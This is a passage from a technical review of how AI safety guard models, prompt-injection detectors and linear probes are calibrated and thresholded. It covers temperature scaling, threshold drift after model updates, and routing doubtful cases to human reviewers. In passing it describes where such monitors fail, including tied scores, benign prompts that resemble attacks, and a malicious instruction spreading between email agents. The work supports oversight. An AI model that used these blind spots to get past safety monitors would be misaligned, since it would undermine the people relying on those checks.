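Temperature scaling was the safest choice, but the gains were small. Llama Guard's average calibration error on prompts fell from 28.5% to 26.3%, and about 1.6 of those 2.2 points came from XSTest, the dataset used to choose the temperature. Only MD-Judge got worse on responses, and it wasn't overconfident to begin with.

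Temperature scaling helped more when T was fitted on labeled examples from the same dataset as the test data. When Liu and colleagues fitted T on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training data, Llama Guard's ECE on the WildGuardMix prompts fell from 28.6% to 19.9%. The temperature fitted on XSTest lowered it only to 26.0%. For Llama Guard 3's verdicts on responses, the XSTest temperature raised ECE from 11.1% to 13.0%, while the WildGuardMix temperature lowered it to 8.6%.

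Contextual calibration seems to work well for prompts, and Liu and colleagues recommend it there when no labelled examples are available. The exception is WildGuard, whose average ECE rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard assigns a single space only a 0.5% probability of being unsafe, so the correction adds about 5.3 to every logit, and any prompt that originally scored above 0.005 is classified as unsafe. ECE fell to 0.2% and 0.1% on the two sets that contain only harmful prompts, but rose from 19.8% to 39.0% on ToxicChat and from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's test set.

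The same thing happened to a lesser degree with Llama Guard 2 and 3. Their averages improved, but on ToxicChat both had an ECE about 7 points higher than before. ToxicChat is the set most like ordinary traffic, so the improved averages depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. An operator whose users are mostly harmless shouldn't expect the same improvement.

Liu and colleagues suggest that, for responses, a blank input is a poor guide to the bias on long texts. The size of the shift also seems to matter. Five guards gave a blank conversation a "safe" probability of about 90% or more, so the correction pushed their scores strongly towards "unsafe", and all five got worse by at least 6.6 points. The only two guards that improved were among the other four, whose shifts were smaller or went the other way.

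Batch calibration failed because it treats a high average score as bias, even when every prompt in the batch is harmful and a good guard's average should be close to 1. It raised WildGuard's ECE on the harmful HarmBench prompts from 6.3% to 30.6%. Liu and colleagues also attribute the method's poor results to differences in the share of harmful content.

The comparison didn't include Platt scaling. *NEXUS* (2026), which describes a safety system for AI agents that use software tools, reports that Platt scaling cut the ECE of a risk score from 0.085 to 0.013. That score came from a small statistical model, not a guard model, and the test had only 128 examples. In principle, the method suits guards like the first Llama Guard, which are both overconfident and too inclined to output "safe". But the offset b also depends on the base rate of harmful content in the examples used to fit it, so those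 examples have to resemble the operator's traffic.

### Asking which label explains the text

Lek and colleagues built a guard that works in the opposite direction. Instead of reading the text and predicting a label, LLaDA-Guard takes each label in turn and measures how well it predicts the text. Its score is

s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

and, if the two labels are equally common, Bayes' theorem gives p(unsafe | text) = σ(s).

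LLaDA-Guard is built on a masked diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. To judge a prompt, LLaDA-Guard puts the label "unsafe" beside it, hides about 15% of the prompt's tokens and records the probability the model gives to the original tokens. It repeats this with three random choices of hidden tokens, averages the results and scales them up to the whole prompt. Then it does the same with the label "safe". When it judges a response, it hides only tokens in the response and leaves the user's prompt visible.

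Suppose the log-probability of a prompt is −120.0 under "unsafe" and −121.5 under "safe". Then s = 1.5, and the probability that the prompt is unsafe is 0.82. This assumes that half of all prompts are unsafe, as in the guard's training data. If the base rate were 1%, the odds formula would give about 0.04 instead.

Lek and colleagues compared it with twelve other guards. The table shows some of them. The AUPRC column shows the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of ranking, averaged over six data sets. The other two columns show averages over those six and a seventh that contains only harmless prompts.

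| Guard | AUPRC | ECE | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.927 | 0.0875 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.873 | 0.0951 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard | 0.927 | 0.1091 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.841 | 0.1274 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.1384 | 0.48 |

Qwen3Guard ranks content best but has the worst ECE of these five. According to Lek and colleagues, it also makes many more mistakes with a confidence above 90% than LLaDA-Guard does. Llama Guard 4 has a slightly lower ECE than Qwen3Guard but by far the highest log-likelihood penalty, which suggests that it makes some of its mistakes with a confidence extremely close to 1. ECE is almost the same whether a wrong verdict has a confidence of 0.99 or 0.99999, but the log-likelihood penalty for that verdict is 2.5 times as high at 0.99999.

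LLaDA-Guard's lead in calibration was small. Its average ECE was 0.0076 below Llama Guard 3's, and it had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven data sets. On the harmless prompts, many of which sound dangerous, its ECE was 0.151, twice Llama Guard 3's.

It is also unclear how much of the lead comes from scoring the text. When Lek and colleagues used the same trained model to predict the label directly, its average F1 fell by 4 points. They report that comparison for F1 and ranking but not for calibration, so the better calibration could come partly from the training data or the underlying model. The method also needs six passes through the network for each verdict, while an ordinary guard needs one.

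ECE figures from different papers are hard to combine because they can differ even for the same guard and data. Liu and colleagues measured 13.9% for Llama Guard 3 on OpenAI's test set, 14.5% on ToxicChat and 13.9% on XSTest. Lek and colleagues measured 7.1%, 7.7% and 7.7% on the same sets. The gap is much larger for the smallest Qwen3Guard on OpenAI's set, where Lek and colleagues measured 28.8% and *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.5%. Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in its strict mode, which counts borderline content as unsafe, and that may explain much of the difference.

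### Training for consistent scores

Pinneri and Louizos had a language model paraphrase chatbot responses, discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and scored the rest with six guards from the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families. When a guard had confidently called a response unsafe, at least one paraphrase changed the verdict to "safe" in 36 to 75% of cases, depending on the guard.

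They then trained each guard to give all versions of a response the same score, without any new labels. They usually avoided using the average as the target, because training towards it made the guards call nearly everything safe. If a few paraphrases scored as much safer than the others, the target was the 25th percentile of the safety scores, so that the guard followed the majority, which scored as less safe. If a few scored as much less safe than the others, the target was the 75th percentile. Otherwise, it was the 40th.

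The training made scores more consistent, as Pinneri and Louizos intended. It also changed calibration, which they hadn't aimed for. They measured expected calibration error (ECE) on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot responses with human labels.

| Guard | Original | Temperature scaling | Paraphrase training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.287 | 0.181 | 0.186 | 0.120 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.174 | 0.182 | 0.118 |
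| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 0.073 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.130 | 0.045 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.484 | 0.322 | 0.428 | 0.220 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.484 | 0.385 | 0.444 | 0.237 |

Pinneri and Louizos see a deep connection between consistency and calibration, but the fitted temperatures suggest a simpler explanation, that the training mostly makes guards less confident. Both Llama Guard models needed a T of 5, the highest in the results, before the training and about 3 after it. The Granite models started close to 1, meaning that their confidence was about right, and ended at 0.75 and 0.57. A T below 1 means that a guard is underconfident. Lowering confidence therefore improved calibration in the overconfident guards but worsened it in the two Granite models. Consistency also can't guarantee calibration, because a guard that gives every response the same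 score is perfectly consistent, whatever that score is.

Both ShieldGemma models were right about 48% of the time in this test, slightly worse than a coin toss. Scoring every response 0.5 would lower their ECE to about 0.02, so the drop from 0.48 to 0.22 doesn't make their scores any more useful for telling harmful responses from harmless ones.

Pham and colleagues extended the idea from wording to format. The same leak of private data can appear as a user's request, as a chatbot's reply, or as one step in the log of an AI agent that uses software tools. All six existing open guards they measured had an ECE above 30% on at least one of three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or rules.

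The researchers rewrote 1,000 labelled cases in several formats and trained a small version of Qwen3Guard on them. For each version of a case, they computed the average probability that the guard gave to the correct label on the other versions. Training penalised the difference between the guard's confidence on that version and this average. For example, the guard was penalised if it was 95% confident about a request but gave the correct label an average probability of only 70% when the same case appeared as a reply or a log. The penalty was heavier for overconfidence than for underconfidence, because the researchers reasoned that low-confidence cases can still be passed to a human.

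Without this penalty, the trained guard's ECE averaged 30.0% on the three benchmarks. Temperature scaling lowered it to 18.5% and contextual calibration to 15.3%. Thermometer, which learns to predict a suitable temperature for each new task, lowered it to 10.3%, and the penalty lowered it to 7.9%. The benchmarks' formats and rules were new to the guard, but the 1,000 cases did include agent logs written by language models. Pham and colleagues don't claim that the result would hold for new kinds of harm or new tools.

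## Safety-Flag: what recalibration changes and what it leaves alone

Temperature scaling, which divides a model's logits by one fitted number, did little for the nine guard models. Hu found with Safety-Flag that it works much better on general-purpose language models, but those models still made exactly the same mistakes after scaling.

Hu took about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, half of them harmful. The items include jailbreak prompts, dialogues, statements about minorities and descriptions of moral or immoral acts. Six open general-purpose models chose between (A) flag and (B) do not flag, and the score was computed from the probabilities of the two letters. For each model, Hu fitted a temperature T on a random half of the items, measured ECE on the other half, and averaged the results over 20 random splits.

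| Model | T | ECE before | ECE after | Wrong verdicts, all items | Wrong verdicts, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 | 46.4% | 33.2% |

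ECE fell by a factor of between 2.8 and 6.0. The last two columns need no "before" and "after", because scaling can't change them.

### Why the verdicts stay the same

Let z be the logit for "flag" minus the logit for "do not flag". The scaled score is σ(z / T), with T above zero. A model flags an item when its score is at least 0.5, which happens exactly when z / T is at least 0. Dividing by a positive number never changes a sign, so scaling doesn't change which items the model flags.

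Scaling also keeps the items in the same order. If one item has a larger z than another, it also has a larger z / T, and so a higher score, because the sigmoid function is increasing. The model's confidence in its verdict is σ(|z| / T), which increases with |z| for any positive T, so the items with the lowest confidence are the same before and after scaling.

Decisions can change at any other fixed cutoff. Suppose an operator blocks whatever Qwen2.5-32B scores at 0.9 or more. On the raw scores, z must be at least 2.2. After scaling with T = 5.9, z must be at least 13, which corresponds to a raw score of 0.999998. An operator who scales the scores but keeps the 0.9 cutoff will therefore block much less. Raising the cutoff on the raw scores to 0.999998 would have the same effect, so scaling does not make any new set of decisions possible.

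Platt scaling also adds an offset b, which moves every score in the same direction and so can change verdicts at 0.5. It keeps the order of the scores but can change which items score closest to 0.5. Hu didn't test it, but OLMo looks like a good candidate because some of its failure to flag apparently came from a bias toward the letter B. When Hu swapped the letters for the two answers on the moral-judgement items, the share of immoral acts OLMo missed fell from 80% to 2%, while its false alarms rose from 3% to 73%.

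### Low calibration error, many missed items

OLMo missed 54% of harmful items despite its low ECE. Qwen2.5-32B, with practically the same ECE before scaling, missed only 9%. One statement OLMo let through was that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

Llama had the opposite fault: it flagged 85% of harmless items, including one person's account of coming out to their parents. Its ECE was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones.

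Calibration alone doesn't explain that contrast. A model that gives 100 items a score of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated on them if 70 are harmful. But it is right about all 70 harmful items, so its confidence there is 0.3 too low, and wrong about all 30 harmless ones, so its confidence there is 0.7 too high. An ECE split by true label therefore depends heavily on which kind of mistake a model makes. Llama got only 15% of harmless items right, and confidence in a two-way verdict can't fall below 0.5, so no temperature could bring its ECE on harmless items below 0.35.

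Dedicated guard models can have the same problem as OLMo. Hu ran four of them on the same items, leaving out the moral judgements. Their ECE ranged from 0.076 to 0.178, against an average of 0.205 for the general-purpose models. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma each wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of harmless items, but Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of the harmful ones and ShieldGemma missed 50%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, which accounts for many of its misses.

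### Sending doubtful items to people

Many platforms automate the decisions a model is confident about and send the rest to human reviewers. How well this works depends on whether mistakes are concentrated among low-confidence items. After scaling, OLMo and Qwen2.5-7B have almost the same ECE, but OLMo is wrong three times as often as Qwen in the half that stays automated.

If reviewers corrected every mistake they saw, reviewing the less confident half would remove 84% of Qwen2.5-32B's mistakes and 62% of OLMo's, compared with 50% for a random half. OLMo does badly partly because it assigns high confidence to wrong answers on whole kinds of content, such as the harmful exchanges in BeaverTails, of which it missed 94%. When Hu instead picked the least confident half within each benchmark, OLMo's error on the automated items fell from 24.7% to 19.3%. That improvement came from knowing which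 benchmark each item was from, and rescaling the scores cannot provide that information.

Hu also had the models state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. For all six models, these stated confidences were better calibrated than the raw letter probabilities but worse at ranking the mistakes. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, found a similar split in Jev, a model that reads instructions in ordinary language but returns a choice or a probability instead of text. Its confidence was useful for selecting items for review in several settings but wasn't consistently calibrated.

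Calibration does help an operator decide how many items to send. If a verdict is right with probability q, a review costs R and an uncorrected mistake costs E, review is worth its price when

(1 − q) × E > R

If a mistake costs ten times as much as a review, every item with q below 0.9 should go to a person. Under this rule, an item that Qwen2.5-32B classifies with a raw confidence of 0.99 would stay automated, but scaling lowers that confidence to 0.69, so the item goes to a reviewer.

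*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of a mistake. At that ratio, review is worthwhile only when q is below 0.36, and the confidence of a two-way verdict never gets that low. Bachar and colleagues instead trained a second model to predict whether the first one's verdict is right. It uses several signals, including the spread of the token probabilities, the stated confidence and whether the first model labelled the evidence or the policy inconclusive. Because it combines signals, it can rank the items differently. They report a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than any single signal gave. However, their cost formula counts each missed mistake as a cost and each caught one as a benefit, which makes review look more worthwhile than under the rule above.

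Hu's figures cover only the items that stay automated, and reviewers make mistakes too, especially when they have too much to read. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) looks at guards that pass risky actions by AI agents to a person for approval. For each of three reviewer capacities, the fewest dangerous actions got through when the guard sent the reviewer only some cases.

### Which model is cheapest, and at what threshold

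Hu compares the models' costs with the formula

cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

where π is the base rate and λ is how many false alarms one miss is worth. Qwen2.5-32B is cheapest in most cases. OLMo takes over when at most about 5% of content is harmful, because it raises few false alarms. The table applies Hu's error rates to 1,000 messages, counting both kinds of mistake equally, and adds the option of not moderating at all.

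| Share harmful | Mistakes with Qwen2.5-32B | Mistakes with OLMo | Mistakes if everything is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 | 320 | 500 |
| 5% | 181 | 120 | 50 |
| 1% | 185 | 102 | 10 |

OLMo beats Qwen2.5-32B in the last two rows, but allowing everything beats both. At any base rate, if misses are given enough weight for OLMo to beat allowing everything, Qwen2.5-32B does better still.

All these losses are calculated at a threshold of 0.5, which an operator can change. Choosing a threshold to suit the base rate and the severity of each kind of error changes decisions, often for the better. But it helps only to the extent that harmful items score higher than harmless ones.

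Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, measured how well moving the threshold works for detectors of prompt injection, which is text written to override a chatbot's instructions. On ordinary test prompts, it works very well. With false alarms held to 1%, a detector built on the language model DeBERTa still caught 98.4% of attacks.

Safety-Flag also includes 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, for instance because they discuss security or system prompts. Of these, 872 came from public collections and 600 were written for the purpose. The table shows how temperature scaling affects the DeBERTa detector and one built on DistilBERT, a smaller model. The first two rows come from ordinary prompts, and the last comes from the harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

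| | DeBERTa, raw | DeBERTa, scaled | DistilBERT, raw | DistilBERT, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.0114 | 0.0052 | 0.0114 | 0.0049 |
| Brier score | 0.0116 | 0.0108 | 0.0153 | 0.0148 |
| False alarms on difficult prompts | 38.3% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 47.0% |

ECE halved, but it was already tiny because ordinary prompts contain few of the cases these detectors get wrong. The Brier score hardly changed, since most of it was refinement loss, which temperature scaling can't reduce.

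Shire and Kim then tried every threshold that kept F1 on ordinary prompts at 0.95 or higher. With the best of them, DeBERTa still wrongly blocked 22.6% of the 872 public prompts, down from 31.4%. In one training run, 32.1% of all the difficult prompts scored 0.9 or more, as high as many real attacks.

A large enough negative offset can bring such scores back below 0.5, although Shire and Kim write that no order-preserving rescaling can. But the offset also pushes every attack with the same score or less below 0.5. Even with a threshold chosen using the difficult prompts' labels, reducing the DistilBERT detector's false-alarm rate on those prompts to 5% lowered its recall to 78.9%.

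Retraining can change the order of the scores. Shire and Kim added 419 difficult harmless examples to the training data, and DeBERTa's false-alarm rate on the 600 purpose-written prompts fell from 48.1% to 0.1%. On the public prompts, it fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%. The new examples resembled the purpose-written prompts, and the improvement apparently carried over very little to prompts written by other people.

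### Scores with nothing in the middle

An operator can't separate items that share a score. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, tested a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict on text and images. Its scores were 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases. When Na set the threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

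Suppose such a guard gives a score of 1 to 850 of 1,000 harmful items and 100 of 1,000 harmless ones, and 0 to the rest. A threshold between 0 and 1 gives a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of 10%. To get the false-positive rate down to 1%, the operator has to stop flagging any of the 950 items that scored 1, and recall drops to zero. Recalibration can replace the 1 with 850/950, or about 0.89, which is the fraction of those items that are harmful, but all 950 still have the same score.

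Some ties are due only to rounding. Logits of 10 and 14 both round to 1.00 after the sigmoid, but a temperature of 5 turns them into 0.88 and 0.94, so logits are worth storing instead of rounded scores. Doing so recovers only an order that was already there, and the tenth of recall in Na's test suggests that little useful order remained.

For comparison, Na built ResponseGuard, which gives its score in a single pass without reasoning. Its ECE was 4.3%, and applying a single temperature lowered it to 1.5%. Sending the least confident half of cases elsewhere cut the error on the rest from 17.2% to 5.5%. But the two guards also have different underlying models and training objectives, and Na tested only one reasoning guard, so the reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

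In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for safety classification and ran it with and without reasoning. Reasoning made the model more accurate overall, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, its average recall was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without. On responses to XSTest prompts, the reasoning version caught 97.4% of harmful cases at a threshold of 0.5, with a false-positive rate of 17.9%. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught 2.6%.

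They also recorded the score after each word of the reasoning. In one example, a harmless prompt's estimated probability of being unsafe rose from 9% at the start to 99% by the end. This fits Yaldiz and colleagues' earlier finding that the final score leaves out doubts about the content.

Sampling the reasoning several times and averaging the verdicts would probably do little to give Na's guard intermediate scores, because a fresh chain of reasoning changed only 2.5% of its verdicts on text. Chegini and colleagues had more success combining the scores produced with and without reasoning. This kept the gain in accuracy and recovered much of the lost recall, because the score without reasoning contains information that the other score has lost.

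### When the ranking survives and the probabilities don't

When the content changes, scores can also lose their calibration but still rank cases well. At Microsoft and other providers, privacy rules may forbid anyone to read the messages a guard has judged. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) addresses this problem by training separate models to estimate the probability that a guard's verdict is correct, given the text and the verdict. It trains on 12 of 13 data sets and tests on the remaining one, leaving out each data set in turn.

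None of these models was well calibrated on the unfamiliar data. The best ECE was 0.206, for a model based on Microsoft's Phi-4 that checked the verdicts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Assuming every verdict was right would have given an ECE of 0.307. The Phi-4 model had an AUROC of 0.781 for ranking correct verdicts above wrong ones.

Both results can occur at once because a new data set can shift all the probabilities in the same direction. Suppose a model's scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 were accurate on the training data, and on a harder data set the odds of a correct verdict at each score are a quarter of what they were. The accurate values are now 0.69, 0.37 and 0.20, so every score is far too high, but the order is still right.

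The quality of the ranking varied, with AUROC falling as low as 0.554 for one pairing of guard and model, which is little better than guessing. The ECE figures are for raw probabilities, so recalibration might have lowered some of them, but a curve fitted on the 12 familiar data sets can't correct for a shift that appears only in the thirteenth.

Even so, the ranking was useful. Qwen3Guard's verdicts were right 68% of the time on average across the data sets. By selecting the verdicts that one model rated most likely to be correct, Faulkner and colleagues could keep about 36% of all verdicts with an error rate of 10%, or 60% with an error rate of 20%. They pooled all 13 data sets for this, so some of the gain may come from telling easy data sets from hard ones.

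Faulkner and colleagues advise operators to choose cutoffs from measured error rates and not to read the probabilities as estimates of accuracy in production. But measuring error rates requires labeled examples, and if nobody is allowed to read the messages, those examples have to come from other data.

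## Fixed thresholds after the model or the inputs change

An operator can choose a threshold without treating the score as a probability. The usual method is to score a set of harmless examples and pick the threshold that flags, say, 1% of them. With 1,000 examples, that is the tenth-highest score. The method uses only the order of the scores, so it works the same whether that score is 0.4 or 0.9998.

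This makes the number of false alarms predictable. If a million harmless messages arrive and they resemble the examples, the classifier will flag about 10,000 of them, however many harmful messages arrive alongside. The method doesn't hold recall constant, so the share of flags that are correct can also change. It also doesn't account for how bad misses and false alarms are, so a 1% limit may set a threshold far from the one those consequences would justify.

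### How many harmless examples are enough

The 1% is an estimate, and a poor one when it is based on few examples. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, tested whether guard models catch harmful instructions to simulated kitchen robots. In one test, they set each guard's threshold so that it flagged exactly one of 71 harmless robot instructions. That is a rate of 1.4%, but the threshold depends on a single score.

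Suppose the threshold is the highest of the 71 scores. The true false-positive rate can exceed 5% only if none of the 71 examples came from the highest-scoring 5% of harmless instructions. The chance of that is 0.95⁷¹, or 2.6%. By the same calculation, the true rate has a 49% chance of exceeding 1%. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give the general formula. If the threshold is the k-th highest of n harmless scores, the chance that the true rate exceeds α is the chance that fewer than k of the n examples come from the top α of harmless inputs:

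P(true rate > α) = Σ C(n, i) × αⁱ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k − 1

The last column below gives the range that contains the true rate 95% of the time.

| Harmless examples | Flagged | Observed rate | Likely true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 1 | 1.4% | 0.04–5.1% |
| 71 | 2 | 2.8% | 0.3–7.6% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 0.5–1.7% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.8–1.2% |

Tong and colleagues also simulated 1,000 data sets and set a threshold on each so that the observed false-positive rate was at most 5%. The true rate was above 5% in about half of them, so an operator who needs to stay under a limit has to aim below it. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that a threshold picked by rank, as here, can guarantee the limit only with a minimum number of harmless examples. To be 95% sure that the true rate is no higher than 1%, an operator needs at least 299 harmless examples, because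 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%.

How much harm a guard catches can depend on whether its threshold is set at the highest or the second-highest score given to a harmless instruction. Some of Karne and Balaji's instructions stated the harmful consequence as a fact, for example that a cat would burn her paws if the robot turned on the stove. Qwen3Guard ranked these instructions above harmless ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. Yet the robot completed the task without a flag in 85% of runs when the threshold was the highest of the 71 harmless scores, and in 19% when it was the second-highest. The 95% interval for the 85% figure was 5% to 98%.

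### When the language model is updated

A linear probe computes a score by multiplying a language model's internal activations by fixed weights and adding the results. Google has added probes to production versions of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). When a developer updates the language model, the model's activations change, so the same probe can give the same prompt a different score.

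Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes on open language models to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then applied the same probe and threshold to the model's next version. They ran 18 test cells, each pairing one update with one set of prompts.

The false-positive rate rose most when Mistral 7B went from its base version to its chat version, from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911, and that drop of 0.0058 was the largest AUROC change in any of the 18 cells. Recall rose from 39.6% to 79.1%, but each flag became much weaker evidence that a prompt was harmful. The likelihood ratio fell from about 39 to about 5, so if 1% of prompts were harmful, precision would fall from 28% to 5%.

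An update can instead make the same threshold flag less content. Between two versions of Mistral's chat model, the false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value and recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUROC again hardly changed.

Across the 18 cells, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and at least halved in one. Shire and Kim also applied a check that flags an AUROC drop of 0.05 or more, or an AUROC below 0.70. It flagged none of the cells.

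Eight of the ten large rises came from a group of nine cells in which most of the updates turned a base model into a chat model. Shire and Kim gave those chat models raw prompts, without the formatting they normally receive, which may have added to the change. Operators are more likely to replace one chat model with the next, and Shire and Kim tested four releases of that kind. One more than doubled the false-positive rate, one, the Mistral update, cut it, and two left it almost unchanged. In the release that more than doubled it, the text that the chat format adds to every prompt had changed along with the model.

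### Why the rate moves when the ranking doesn't

Suppose the probe's raw scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless prompts and 2 for harmful ones. The AUROC is then 0.92, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts. The table shows what happens if an update changes every score in the same way.

| Effect of the update | False-positive rate at 2.33 | Recall at 2.33 | Threshold that restores 1% |
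|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 37% | 2.33 |
| Every score rises by 0.5 | 3.4% | 57% | 2.83 |
| Every score rises by 1.3 | 15% | 83% | 3.63 |
| Every score falls by 0.5 | 0.2% | 20% | 1.83 |
| Every score is multiplied by 1.5 | 6.0% | 67% | 3.49 |

The order of the prompts, and so the AUROC, is the same in every row. The third row comes close to what happened with Mistral 7B. In the last row, the harmless scores still average 0 but are more spread out, so more of them reach 2.33.

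Low false-positive rates are especially sensitive. With a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts, a rise of 0.5 multiplies the rate by about 2.5 instead of 3.4. When Shire and Kim set their thresholds at 5%, the rate doubled or halved in six of the 18 cells instead of eleven, so a 5% threshold still isn't safe.

Real scores don't follow a bell curve exactly. To test whether changes in the scores' mean and spread explain the real changes in the false-positive rate, Shire and Kim took the harmless prompts' scores from before each update and adjusted only their mean and standard deviation to match those from after it. In 90.5% of 63 comparisons, which covered several layers of the updated models, the adjusted scores changed the false-positive rate by an amount within a factor of 1.5 of the real change. Adjusting only the mean achieved this in 73% of comparisons. The method needs the scores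 from after the update, so it explains the change but can't forecast it.

### Resetting the threshold

The operator can fix this by running the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and setting the new 1% threshold from their scores. With 1,000 prompts, the threshold is again the tenth-highest score. The operator needs no new labels, but must have kept the prompts themselves and not just their old scores. A developer can do the same with OpenAI's endpoint, since OpenAI warns in its guide that upgrades may require recalibration.

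In the nine cells where Shire and Kim report this repair, the false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. These are averages over many random splits of the data. After a single reset on 1,000 prompts, the true false-positive rate could still be between about 0.5% and 1.7% because of the sampling error shown earlier.

In the bell-curve example, resetting the threshold also restores recall to 37%, but real updates can change the ranking slightly. For Mistral 7B, recall was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the reset. Recall stayed close to its old level or rose in the other cells that allow this comparison, except for the same Mistral update on a second set of prompts.

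Instead of using stored prompts, an operator could use live traffic to choose a new threshold that flags the same share of prompts as the old one did. This worked well when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, recall fell to between 21% and 32%, because the classifier still flagged the same number of prompts although five times as many were harmful.

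If an update destroys a classifier's ranking, changing the threshold won't help. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) describes simulations in which safety classifiers failed outright after small changes to their input embeddings (lists of numbers representing a text). The paper recommends retraining such classifiers with every model update. The real updates that Shire and Kim tested damaged the ranking much less, so it makes sense to check AUROC on old labelled prompts before deciding whether to reset the threshold or retrain the classifier.

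### When the inputs change

A threshold can also fail when only the inputs change. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. One detector's false-positive rate stayed near 5% on other Dolly prompts. On harmless messages from real chatbot users, it flagged 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on which language model it was reading.

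The threshold was based on only 200 prompts, but sampling error doesn't explain the gap. Thresholds set on equally small samples of real users' messages gave lower false-positive rates on such messages. A likelier reason is that the detector had already used Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, so it gave similar prompts unusually low scores.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) found an even larger change with DonkeyRail, a guardrail for AI agents that answer email. DonkeyRail compares each reply with earlier emails the agent has read and flags replies that copy too much, because a malicious instruction can spread by getting agents to repeat it. Xiao set the threshold just above the fourth-highest score among 192 harmless replies, which allowed at most three alerts. None of the replies triggered an alert, so the four highest scores must have been tied.

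Xiao then gave the agents new harmless requests and emails in new formats. DonkeyRail flagged 15 of 192 replies (7.8%) written by GPT-6 Luna and 69 of 192 (35.9%) written by GPT-6.1 Sol. The 192 calibration replies came from only 24 request templates, but even if they carry only as much information as 24 independent examples, chance would almost never produce a rate as high as 35.9%, though it could account for some of the 7.8%. Half the requests asked the agent to quote an email or reuse a template, so neither rate is an estimate for ordinary email. Because the requests and the email formats changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

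Some thresholds carry over to new data. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports tests on two models that read both text and images. Thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate met that target on new data in 7 of 16 configurations for one model and 5 of 16 for the other, but in the worst configuration the rate was 79%. To tell in advance whether a threshold will carry over, an operator needs harmless examples from the new source.

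Calibrating the scores first doesn't solve this. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), thresholds set at 5% on one benchmark flagged 16–17% of harmless inputs on another. With two kinds of calibrated scores, the figures were 17.4% and 19.5%.

Even perfectly calibrated scores wouldn't guarantee a constant false-positive rate. Suppose a forum starts to get twice as many messages that score 0.3. If the scores are calibrated, 70% of those messages are harmless, so a threshold of 0.3 now flags twice as many harmless messages with that score. Under the cost rule, the operator should keep the same threshold, because a message with a 30% chance of being harmful is as risky as before. An operator with a fixed limit on false alarms would have to raise the threshold.

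### Keeping a share of decisions automatic

Operators can also use a threshold to control how many cases go to human reviewers. Pham and colleagues tested this with UniGuard, the guard they trained on the same cases in several formats. They used held-out training cases to choose a confidence cutoff at which the guard would decide at least 80% of them automatically, then kept that cutoff on three benchmarks with new formats or rules.

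The comparison baseline was trained without the calibration loss, a penalty for mismatched confidence. F1 here covers only the cases that each guard decided automatically.

| Benchmark | Decided automatically, baseline | Decided automatically, with the loss | F1, baseline | F1, with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 34% | 73% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| PolicyGuardBench | 42% | 78% | 79.9% | 67.2% |
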